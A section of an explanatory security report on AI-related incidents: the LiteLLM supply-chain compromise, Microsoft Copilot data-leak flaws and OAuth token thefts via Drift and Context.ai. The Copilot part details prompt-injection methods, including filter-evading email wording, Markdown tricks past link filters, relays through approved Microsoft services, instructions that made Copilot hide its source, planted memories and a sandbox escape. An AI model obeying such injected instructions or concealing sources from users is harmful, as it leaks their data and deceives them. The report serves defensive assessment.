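*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company put a configuration file in a public project. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. LiteLLM quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The platform had that token so that its agents could open pull requests, which requires far less access.

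The attacker used the owner's access to point the release process at a lookalike project. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but that week the company had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, letting any two engineers start and approve one. The attacker had also stolen two engineers' tokens. An auditor who checked the approval rule two weeks earlier would have correctly described the stricter version. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to switch off the rule anyway, but they believe the attacker preferred using the engineers' tokens, which was less noticeable.

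A missing signature did not make this release stand out, as it did with Cline's tampered release. LiteLLM (2026) says it has since replaced its stored signing key with a method that doesn't need one. This makes it harder to steal a key, but would not by itself stop someone who controls the pipeline.

Users who had pinned an earlier version were still protected, but the official Docker images were no longer safe. KIberblick's German report *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) lists the labels that led to malicious images, including "latest" and "main-stable". Such labels move to new images over time, so a customer who had chosen "main-stable" for safety received the malware.

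### What an AI bill of materials would have shown

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An AI bill of materials adds the models, datasets and AI services the software uses. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, asks whether a company could identify which systems used a compromised component and which keys it would have to change.

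Tidewell could answer the first part with a good inventory. Suppose one of its programmers had installed the same Cursor plug-in as McMahon. A list of the tools staff had chosen would show the plug-in but not LiteLLM, while a list that included indirect dependencies would show both. Tidewell could have searched the fuller list on the afternoon of 24 March and known within minutes where to look.

The inventory would have given no warning. Its entry for version 1.82.8 would have had the right package name and publisher. Trivy would not have appeared in a customer's list of LiteLLM's components, because LiteLLM used Trivy to check its software but did not ship the scanner. LiteLLM's own list would have included Trivy only if that list covered build tools.

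An inventory of Tidewell's running software can also miss temporary machines. A build server that installed the bad version at noon and shut down ten minutes later could have lost every secret it held. LiteLLM's advisory therefore included volunteers' scripts that search build logs for the two version numbers. A component list rarely records which credentials each machine could reach, so Tidewell would need a separate record to answer the second part of Neely's question.

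### Which part of the risk comes from AI

Most of this is ordinary software risk. Days after the LiteLLM attack, PyPI dealt with similar malware in telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, and its advice to both projects would suit any Python library. The known malware stole credentials and did not alter the models' behaviour, a risk covered in the section on poisoned training data. The gateway's later flaws were also common in other software. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the open internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required none.

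AI adds a new and valuable collection of keys, held in one place behind a library that many users do not know they have. DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI, all popular tools for building AI software, had to exclude the bad versions on the day of the March attack. The October malware targeted the gateway more directly. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same method of running whenever Python starts, and Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* adds that the malware also took the model providers' keys stored in LiteLLM.

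Criminals can easily make money from those keys. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the cloud-security company Wiz that the October release was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was checking which AI models could be used through stolen Amazon cloud accounts. When criminals run models on such accounts, the owners are billed for the usage.

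## Microsoft 365 Copilot: repeated data-leak flaws, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft runs Microsoft 365 Copilot on its own servers and can change it at any time. Unlike LiteLLM's users, Copilot's customers cannot read the software they use or stay on an older version if they distrust a new one.

Between June 2025 and December 2026, outside researchers published four sets of data-leak flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant that Tidewell uses. CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, a separate consumer product. Microsoft has fixed them all, and nobody has reported a victim.

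Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) describes three more such flaws, which Microsoft disclosed on a single day in May 2026. In August, Lahav's *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) showed how a malicious document could let an attacker send prompts to a victim's Copilot and read the answers.

### EchoLeak, step by step

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Aim Labs' own account is Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025).

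The attack started with an email, which could come from any outside address. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email, though the victim does have to ask a question that makes Copilot retrieve it.

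An attacker cannot know what the employee will ask, so Ravia tried to make one email match many questions. Retrieval systems often convert each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetch the pieces whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A short email has one embedding and matches a narrow range of questions. Ravia wrote a long email, expecting the system to split it into pieces, each with its own embedding. Ravia presented each piece as a guide to a different office subject, such as staff induction or leave, and included the same instructions in every piece.

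Ravia also considered garbling each copy slightly, such as by swapping letters for similar-looking symbols. A language model can still read such text, but its embedding may differ greatly from the original's. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the cosine similarity between a text and its garbled copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. Two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science, scored higher. Ravia did not use this trick because he did not know which embedding model Copilot used. With the guide format alone, Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics, though he gives no success rate.

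The email then had to pass Microsoft's injection classifier, a filter meant to catch hidden instructions before they reach the model. Ravia worded the instructions as if they were for the email's recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let them through. He thinks such filters are hard to train because injected instructions can take so many forms and good examples of real ones are scarce.

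The central instruction was to find the most sensitive information in the model's input and put it into a web address belonging to the attacker. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the company directs the model to data from inside it. It is a specific case of the confused deputy that David C describes. Ravia argues that the narrower name will help engineers build a narrower defence, much as naming one kind of memory error helped them build a check for it. Aim was promoting a guardrail product based on this idea, but his argument has merit, because an outsider's email seldom has a good reason to refer to the rest of an employee's files.

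Next, the attacker needed a way to get the data out. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and a Markdown link with stolen text in its address would send that text to the attacker when the employee clicked it. Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot removed links to outside sites. But the filter did not recognise an alternative Markdown format, in which the address goes on a separate line and the link refers to it by a label.

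Browsers load images automatically, so using an image removed the need for a click. The same notation got the image's address past the filter. But the browser still would not contact the attacker's site, because the site was not on Copilot's content security policy, a list of the sites from which a web page may load content.

Ravia searched the listed sites for one that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint service did so only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site, but a Microsoft Teams service did so without this condition. The employee's browser therefore requested an image from Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen text.

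The email also included a request, citing compliance, that its "recipient" never mention it. Copilot then left the email out of the sources it showed, so the employee had little reason to suspect anything.

The attack could leak anything in the model's input at that moment, including the conversation so far and any documents Copilot had retrieved. This is less than the "complete compromise" Ravia claims, because files Copilot had not retrieved were not in the input.

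In *EchoLeak*, a later academic case study, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the attack the first known case of someone weaponising a prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system. The word "weaponising" could mislead, because the only known attacks were the researchers' own. Willison (2025), in a note on Ravia's article, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions can be right, because according to Ravia the earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or tightly limited what could leak.

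### SearchLeak: a link that contained the instructions

A year later, the data-security company Varonis found another data-leak flaw in Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that needed one click. The attacker sent a link to Copilot's search page on a genuine Microsoft address, so it was unlikely to make a careful employee suspicious or be caught by an email filter. The link included a search query, which Copilot followed as instructions.

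The defence failed because it took effect too late. Microsoft knew that a model's answer might contain HTML, the code used to build web pages, so Copilot wrapped each finished answer to make the browser display any code as plain text. But Copilot's answers appear on screen bit by bit, as the model produces them, and the browser requested the image before Copilot had applied the wrapping.

The image again had to come from an approved site, so Taler used Bing, which can search for pictures similar to one at a web address the user supplies. Bing's servers must fetch that picture to run the search. In the attack, the address pointed to the attacker's server and contained the subject line of one of the victim's emails, so the attacker received it when Bing tried to fetch the picture. Many companies put login codes in subject lines. Taler writes that the same method could reach calendar entries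 and files, because Copilot could access everything the victim could.

Two of the three flaws belong to types that web security specialists have known for years. Taler argues that the AI made them exploitable, because without the injected query the attacker had no way of getting an image into the page. The Next Web reports that Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical. (A CVE number is a public label for a particular flaw.)

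### CoSnitch: a consumer product that revealed its own weak point

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) concerns Copilot Personal, the consumer product, so Tidewell's office assistant was not affected. An employee might still connect Copilot Personal to a mailbox that contains work email.

The victim again had to click a link. A link to Copilot Personal could fill in a prompt, but the user normally had to press Enter to run it. An undocumented setting in the link removed that step. Varonis researchers found the setting by asking Copilot how a prompt could run automatically. When the reply was that this was impossible, they asked why. After several rounds, one refusal included the setting's name and a description of the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. The researchers tried the setting and found that it still worked.

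The injected prompt could then make Copilot Personal search any accounts the user had connected, such as Gmail or Google Drive. The attack did not need an image to send the data out, because Copilot Personal can fetch web pages to summarise them. The prompt contained instructions to put the stolen text in a web address and fetch that address. In one test, the attack retrieved an email containing a password.

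Varonis found another flaw, in which hidden instructions on a web page could add an entry to Copilot's memory when a user asked Copilot to summarise the page. This memory carries over between conversations, and the entry stayed until the user found and deleted it, even if they changed their password. In one demonstration, the researchers used such an entry to make Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless. Varonis does not say whether Microsoft's fix also removed existing entries.

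Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026. United Nations University lists the flaw as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

### ReLeak: three more ways out

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team announced three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). As with EchoLeak, an outsider sent an email, and an employee later asked an ordinary question that made Copilot retrieve it. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of the three.

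The CVE-2026-124115 attack used an image and Bing. In *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian account of the research, Antipov (2026) notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but had needed a click. Microsoft's fix for SearchLeak therefore left at least one route through Bing open. Microsoft fixed CVE-2026-124115 on 15 November.

A less obvious attack, CVE-2026-124132, used the files Copilot generates. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents, and the email made it save one containing a link with confidential text in the address. In the tests, Microsoft's servers, which process new files in the background, contacted that address between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the document. Closing Copilot once the file was saved would not have stopped the leak. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 11 November.

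The last attack, CVE-2026-78501, used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off. Antipov says Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. The researchers got around this restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 September, and the flaw's severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. Customers can also give the interpreter to agents they build with Microsoft's tools, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

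Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Fixing the sandbox therefore took between four and about seven weeks, and fixing the Bing route took at least twelve.

### What recurs and what is new

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | CoSnitch | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Where the attacker put the instructions | Email | Link | Link; web page for the memory flaw | Email |
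| What the victim did | Asked an ordinary question | Clicked | Clicked; asked for a summary for the memory flaw | Asked an ordinary question |
| Defences that failed | Injection classifier, link filter, list of approved sites | Wrapping of the answer, list of approved sites | The need to press Enter | Injection classifier, sandbox's network block |
| What contacted the attacker's server | Microsoft Teams | Bing | Copilot's page-fetching feature | Bing, background file processing, code sandbox |
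| New element | No click needed | Image loads before the answer is finished | Copilot's answers disclose the flaw; planted memories | Data leaves through generated files and code |

In every case, the model followed instructions that the user had not written, and one of Microsoft's own services delivered the data. Attackers could get their instructions in just by changing the wording of an email or link. Ways to get data out were harder to find, but they became more numerous as the product grew. An assistant that only writes text can leak data through links and images, and the ability to save files and run code adds further routes, some of which depend on non-AI services such as background file processing.

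ReLeak also helps show how far the earlier fixes went. Ravia, Taler and Varonis explain the flaws in detail but do not describe Microsoft's fixes, so their accounts do not show whether Microsoft blocked one attack route or a whole class of them. The return of email injection in 2026, and of Bing as a relay within months of SearchLeak, suggests that Microsoft mostly blocked particular routes. Cato, as quoted by Faisal, says "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

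### Microsoft's side

Cato's verdict is somewhat harsh. Microsoft had put several defences around the model, which is what David C and NIST recommend for a flaw that nobody knows how to remove. The researchers who found EchoLeak needed a separate trick to get past each defence, and Taler notes that SearchLeak would have failed if any one of its three flaws had been missing. Such layers make leaks harder to find, though still possible, and Microsoft can block an attack that relies on several flaws by fixing one of them.

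Microsoft can also fix the service for everyone at once, so Copilot's customers don't have to search for machines with a bad version, whereas LiteLLM's users did. In its advisory on EchoLeak, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft told customers that it had already fully mitigated the flaw and that they didn't need to do anything. The Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, on one of the flaws from May 2026, also requires no action from customers.

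Microsoft published the EchoLeak advisory only for transparency, since there was no update to install. Without these notices and the researchers' articles, customers might never have learned of the flaws. They still learn of flaws late. Microsoft knew of EchoLeak for about four months before it finished the repair, and of CoSnitch for about eight. Microsoft had good reason to stay silent, because an early announcement would have helped attackers more than customers, who could not have installed a fix. But because of that silence, a customer who checked the public record in October 2026, for example, would have found no mention of two ReLeak flaws that were still open.

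Copilot can leak data despite Microsoft's rule that a person must start or approve any action that sends content out. In these attacks, it displayed an image, saved a file or ran code rather than sending an email or chat message. According to Antipov, ReLeak did not require the employee to confirm any additional permission.

### Whether attackers use indirect prompt injection

Nobody has publicly documented a criminal use of these four sets of flaws. Microsoft's advisory marks EchoLeak as not exploited, and Ravia reports Microsoft's confirmation that no customers were affected. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reports that there was no public evidence of exploitation when Varonis disclosed SearchLeak. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone exploited CoSnitch. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*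 (2026) reports that Cato has seen no sign that anyone exploited ReLeak.

Microsoft's statement about whether EchoLeak was exploited is more reliable than the researchers' statements about the other flaws. Microsoft's servers made the requests that carried the data out, so it could in principle search its records for them, although Ravia does not say how Microsoft checked. Varonis and Cato can only report what they happened to come across. Varonis also warns that a CoSnitch leak looks like any other page that Copilot fetches, and that the planted memories leave nothing in the logs that security tools examine, so it would probably not know if someone had used CoSnitch quietly.

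Outside Copilot, the 2026 theft of Cline's publishing token very probably involved indirect prompt injection. It is good evidence that outsiders have used the technique against a working system, but weak evidence that criminals make money from it, since the attacker may only have been a bug hunter showing off.

The difference between Cline and Copilot is probably due in part to secrecy. A working attack on Cline was public while its agent was still running, whereas Copilot's flaws became public only after Microsoft had fixed them. To use EchoLeak in early 2025, an attacker would have had to get past several defences without being able to see how the product worked. Criminals have easier options. TeamPCP, for example, obtained LiteLLM's credentials without manipulating any model.

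That obstacle is shrinking. Cato's researchers found the ReLeak flaws with the help of AI agents, which wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers can use agents the same way, and they have no reason to report what they find. So although the lack of known victims up to December 2026 is reassuring about the past, it doesn't reliably indicate the risk over the next few years.

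### What a customer can assess

If Tidewell had reviewed Copilot in early August 2026, it would have asked in its questionnaire whether Microsoft filters injected instructions, limits the sites from which images can load, and cuts off the code sandbox from the network. Microsoft could have answered yes to all three in good faith and pointed to its documentation, although it had already received a report of at least one of the ReLeak flaws. The same answers were more accurate by mid-November, but Tidewell would not have noticed the difference.

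A vulnerability scan would not have helped, because Tidewell has no copy of Copilot to compare with a list of known flaws. An outside test report, such as Casaba's, is better evidence, but a report written before Copilot could save files doesn't cover leaks through saved files.

Anyone with access to Copilot can read its list of approved sites, because the browser needs the list to enforce it. Ravia published the whole list in 2025, and it included Bing. A reader could have asked that summer which of the listed services would fetch an address supplied by a stranger. That question led Taler to Bing a year later, and Taler now recommends that security teams review such lists. Tidewell can review Microsoft's list but cannot remove a site from it, so it can only report any problem it finds.

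Tidewell can also test how the assistant behaves. It could set up an account containing only invented data, email it a harmless instruction from outside, such as to end every answer with a particular word, and then ask Copilot ordinary questions. If the word appears, an outsider's text can steer the assistant. If it doesn't, Tidewell has learned much less, because the filter may have caught that wording and might miss another. The test takes little effort to repeat, so a company could run it every month and whenever Microsoft announces a new capability. It would not have revealed the routes ReLeak used to get data out, which took specialists to find.

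Monitoring the company's own network is of limited use against these leaks. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, an employee's browser contacted only Microsoft, and Microsoft's servers contacted the attacker. To notice the leak, Tidewell would have had to decrypt the browser's traffic to Microsoft and examine the full addresses. ReLeak's file and code attacks sent the data from Microsoft's servers, where Tidewell's firewall could not inspect it. Taler suggests looking for Copilot links with suspicious queries, which is sensible but incomplete. Attacks using Reprompt, an earlier flaw that Varonis found in Copilot Personal, fetched later commands from the attacker's server, so, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, the starting prompt did not show what the attacker was after.

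Ravia believes that no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. Customers can still limit what a leak would expose, and this is the most dependable measure because it works whichever route the attacker finds. Old shared folders that the whole company can read are a good place to start. WinBuzzer likewise advises security teams to limit the data stores AI can reach. Varonis recommends checking which other accounts are connected to the assistant and treating it like an employee with broad access.

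Limiting what the assistant can see makes it less useful and doesn't protect the mailbox, which the assistant needs and where passwords, login codes and reset links tend to collect. Tidewell might reasonably give Copilot to most of its staff but not to the finance director.

Before renewing the contract, Tidewell could ask Microsoft about three things it can't learn from its own tests: how long reported flaws usually stay open, whether Microsoft searches its logs for earlier exploitation of each flaw, and whether customers are told about new capabilities and can leave them switched off. The last matters most for reassessment because, without notice, Tidewell's list of the ways data can leave will be out of date whenever Microsoft adds another.

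## Drift and Context.ai: stolen access tokens held by AI services

Microsoft runs both Copilot and the mailboxes that Copilot reads, but many other AI services need access tokens to reach data that a different company stores. Two attacks exploited this kind of access without deceiving a model. In August 2025, attackers used tokens held by Drift, an AI chat agent for companies' sales websites, to copy customer records out of Salesforce. In April 2026, the hosting company Vercel disclosed an intrusion that began at Context.ai, a small AI company. A Vercel employee had given one of Context.ai's products broad access to a company Google account.

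### How an OAuth grant works

Suppose a saleswoman at Tidewell signs up for an AI tool that drafts presentations and wants it to use her files in Google Drive. The tool sends her browser to Google, where she logs in with her password and a second factor, such as a code from her phone. Google then shows her a consent screen listing the permissions, called scopes, that the tool requests. If she agrees, Google issues tokens that cover those scopes, and the tool never receives her password.

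Scopes differ greatly in what they allow. *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* (Agarwal, 2026) describes one that only lets an app send email as the user. The full Drive scope lets an app read, change and delete every file the user can see, including files that colleagues have shared. The full mailbox scope even lets an app set up filters that quietly forward or hide messages.

The tool usually gets two tokens. It sends the access token with each request for data, and that token typically expires after about an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer, and according to Agarwal, it often works until somebody revokes it. The tool uses it to get new access tokens without asking her again, so an agent can update her slides overnight. The tool's maker keeps the refresh token on its own servers.

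Multi-factor authentication protects the login, which is over by the time the tool receives its tokens. Google can't demand a phone code each time the tool fetches a file, because the user may not be there to enter it. Someone who steals the refresh token therefore skips the login. Some providers also require a secret that identifies the tool, but a thief who has broken into the tool maker's servers may find that too. The tokens often still work after the user changes their password, which Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists among the reasons they are so useful to attackers.

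### Drift: one vendor's tokens for hundreds of companies

Drift belongs to Salesloft, which makes sales software. As The Record explains, customers typically connect Drift to Salesforce, an online service where companies keep their sales contacts and support requests. Drift held a token for each of these connections.

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to find out how the attackers got those tokens. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, a website for customers' security reviews, summarises Mandiant's findings. The intrusion began on 22 March 2025. The attackers used access tokens for Salesloft's GitHub account to explore its projects, and copied both code and stored secrets. By June they had added a guest user and set up automated jobs. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' OAuth tokens.

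In September, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into GitHub, how they moved from there to Amazon, or why the OAuth tokens were in the cloud environment. The attackers probably reached Amazon using the stolen secrets described in Mandiant's closing summary. Salesloft has still not explained how they got the GitHub tokens.

According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, the attackers then exported data from one company's Salesforce account after another, from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. They counted the records of each type, then copied them, including lists of users and support cases. Support cases can contain credentials because people asking for help sometimes paste in a password or key. The attackers searched the exported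 data for Amazon keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google thinks collecting such credentials was their main aim. The attackers deleted their export jobs afterwards, but the logs survived.

Larsen told CyberScoop (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*) that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. His colleague Tyler McLellan said that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Salesforce referred to "a small number of customers", and The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that 22 companies had so far confirmed they were affected. Google's number is the most useful guide to the scale, although it counts possible victims. When Google published its warning, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in its current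 investigations, but that was within three weeks of the first thefts.

Salesloft first warned customers on 19 August, and the next day it worked with Salesforce to revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Google said the attacks then stopped. Revoking the tokens was effective because it disabled every stolen copy at once, but the attackers had already had twelve days to use them.

Salesloft also told customers, wrongly, that the incident did not affect anyone who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. Customers who relied on this statement might have stopped investigating too soon. More than a week later, on 28 August, Larsen and colleagues added that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's office suite for companies. Google now advised customers to treat every token connected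 to Drift as potentially compromised. The software company Elastic had not been notified that it was affected, but it investigated anyway and found that one of its mailboxes had been open to the attackers through Drift Email.

Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, the last day in Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion, and brought it back on 16 September with new credentials.

Customers had little chance of detecting the theft with their own defences. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the attackers used valid tokens and sent their queries through Salesforce's normal interface, so their activity resembled that of any other connected program. But the queries came from internet addresses outside the known list that Drift used, many of them belonging to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. A customer that had accepted Drift's token only from the listed addresses would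 probably have blocked the export. Clari/Salesloft now recommends this kind of restriction to customers who connect Clari, its other main product, to Salesforce.

### Context.ai: one employee's grant

Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025. People could sign up on their own and have AI agents build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. The agents could also act in the user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google Workspace settings allowed this.

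Trend Micro first dated the compromise of Context.ai to June 2024, 22 months before Vercel's disclosure. On 21 April 2026 it corrected the date to about February 2026, roughly two months before the disclosure, based on Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai*. Hudson Rock collects credentials that criminals have stolen with malware. Its data included one Context.ai employee's computer infected with Lumma, which steals saved passwords and tokens. The employee had been searching for cheats for the online game Roblox, and such cheats often carry Lumma. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* gives the date of infection as 17 February.

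February is the best available date, but it is less certain than many reports suggest. Hudson Rock calls the link "highly probable", mainly because it had no other infection on record for Context.ai. It also cites the employee's visits to Vercel's settings pages, but those pages belonged to Context.ai's own project and would not have given access to Vercel's internal systems. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai among its sources. However, Context.ai's statement of 19 April begins with a break-in in March. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* reported two days later that the company had updated its statement without explaining how the attackers got in.

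In March, the attackers entered Context.ai's Amazon environment, where the company stored its users' OAuth tokens. Context.ai noticed the intrusion, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer, and shut down the environment and the product. It did not realise that the attackers had probably taken tokens until Vercel contacted it in April. The delay was serious because the shutdown did not by itself cancel the stolen tokens. AI Office Suite users had no reason to revoke the access they had granted, and some may have assumed that it had ended with the product.

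According to Vercel (2026), the attackers then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. Vercel has not disclosed the exact steps. Trend Micro suggests the attackers may have used Google's single sign-on, credentials they found in email or files, or another connected tool.

The attackers wanted customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it runs and often include database passwords and keys for other services. Vercel's customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading its value again. The attackers listed and decrypted variables without that mark. Customers had to mark each variable themselves and could easily forget. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* reports that Vercel now marks variables as sensitive by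 default.

Trend Micro recounts that one Vercel customer received a notice from OpenAI about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's 19 April announcement telling customers to replace their keys. The customer said the key had never existed anywhere but on Vercel. If he was right, at least one stolen key was already circulating by 10 April. This is one person's report, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew of the attack then.

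Vercel initially identified a "limited subset" of affected customers. It found a few more after searching almost a petabyte of logs, according to CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems*. It also found customer accounts that someone had apparently compromised without going through Vercel's systems. Vercel had given no total by then. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026. It told customers to replace any exposed credentials before deleting a Vercel project.

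CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* noted that each company put some of the blame on the other. Vercel traced the attack to Context.ai's compromise, while Context.ai pointed to the Google settings that had let one employee grant wide permissions. Both were partly right, because Context.ai lost the token and Vercel had allowed an employee to create it without review.

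### Whether these were AI security failures

The OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026), an automatically generated entry in its monitor of AI incidents, includes the case because the attackers exploited a third-party AI tool. The attack did not depend on any failure of the AI. If Context.ai had made an ordinary calendar app with the same permissions, the stolen token would have opened the same Google account. Similarly, Drift's tokens would have been just as useful to the attackers if people had typed all of its replies. Testers who tried to mislead Drift's chat agent or Context.ai's agents would therefore have learned nothing about either theft. EchoLeak, by contrast, required a model that followed a stranger's instructions.

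Security specialists also knew about the problem before these products existed. After the Drift thefts, Cory Michal, AppOmni's security chief, told CyberScoop that OAuth tokens and connections between cloud services had long been a blind spot in most large companies.

AI tools can make the problem worse. An agent that prepares a presentation from someone's email, files and calendar needs to read them, so its maker has a reason to request wide scopes. It also becomes more useful with each service it can reach. Drift could connect to Slack and Google Workspace as well as Salesforce, and a break-in at such a vendor can expose all of a customer's connections at once. Many AI tools are free to try, so an employee can connect one in a few minutes without asking anybody. Security researchers cited by IT Brief New Zealand say that such connections often persist long after setup, largely unseen by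 central security teams.

The evidence for this is mostly two incidents and the opinions of security vendors. None of the accounts compares the scopes that AI tools request with those that other applications request. Individual staff adopting a tool on their own was central to the Vercel incident but much less so to the Drift one, because companies had generally connected Drift to Salesforce on purpose. A sales chat product without a language model might well have needed the same Salesforce access. Both incidents were ordinary token thefts, and AI contributed mainly by giving staff and companies new reasons to hand out tokens.

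Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspects that AI helped the attackers, because they moved quickly and knew Vercel's systems well. Trend Micro notes that ordinary scripts could explain some of the speed. Even if Rauch is right, attackers using AI is a different problem from weaknesses in the AI tools a company uses.

### What a questionnaire would have covered

If Tidewell had considered buying Drift in early 2025, it would have sent Salesloft a security questionnaire. Clari/Salesloft currently advertises yearly outside audits, yearly penetration tests, cyber insurance, single sign-on for its staff, and a programme for outsiders to report flaws. Salesloft could have truthfully given the same answers then, and Tidewell would have had little reason to reject Drift. The attackers got in on 22 March, and Tidewell would not have learned that anything was wrong for another five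 months.

It would have been more useful for Tidewell to ask whether one stolen credential could expose every customer's tokens. By McLellan's account it could, though Salesloft may not have known this. Tidewell could also have asked how quickly Salesloft could revoke all tokens, and whether customers could limit the addresses from which their tokens could be used. These questions are about the damage after a break-in, and the answers depend less on whether the vendor has kept attackers out so far.

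Even good questionnaire answers would need updating. A questionnaire from January 2026 would have listed none of the three new subprocessors that Clari/Salesloft announced between February and May 2026 for services including Drift. A subprocessor is another company that handles customer data on the vendor's behalf, and one of these three was a chatbot company.

Context.ai had security certifications, but they would have been weak evidence that it was secure. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reports that Context.ai obtained them through Delve, a compliance start-up that LiteLLM had also used. An anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve of faking customer data and using auditors who approved whatever they received. Delve denied this. Context.ai has since changed providers and hired an independent firm to examine it again.

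Nobody at Vercel had a reason to ask for the certificates, so their quality made no difference there. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* points out that Context.ai had no contract with Vercel and had not gone through Vercel's checks for new suppliers. Forrester sensibly recommends that companies assess every outside application that can read their data, whether or not they pay for it, but companies first have to know which applications those are.

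### What a list of grants would have shown

Google Workspace already keeps such a list, which shows administrators the outside apps staff have connected, how many people use each, and which scopes each has. Agarwal recommends downloading the list because the on-screen version often hides some scopes. If Vercel had reviewed the list at any time between the employee's sign-up and the theft, it could have found Context.ai there with very broad permissions and revoked the grant.

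The list would not have revealed the theft. Context.ai's entry looked the same whether Context.ai or a thief was using the token, so a review in April would have found the same app and scopes as one in February. Hudson Rock had the employee's stolen credentials for more than a month before Vercel's disclosure, and argues that revoking them immediately would have prevented the attack. Hudson Rock sells monitoring for stolen credentials, so it has an interest in this claim, but the claim is probably right if the attack began with the February infection.

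Prevention would have been more reliable. Google lets administrators block every outside app that they have not approved, and Agarwal and Forrester both concluded that this would have stopped the employee's grant. However, somebody then has to answer requests for approval. If Tidewell's staff had to wait three weeks for a decision on each new AI tool, some would probably copy their work into a personal account and use the tool there, where Tidewell could not see it.

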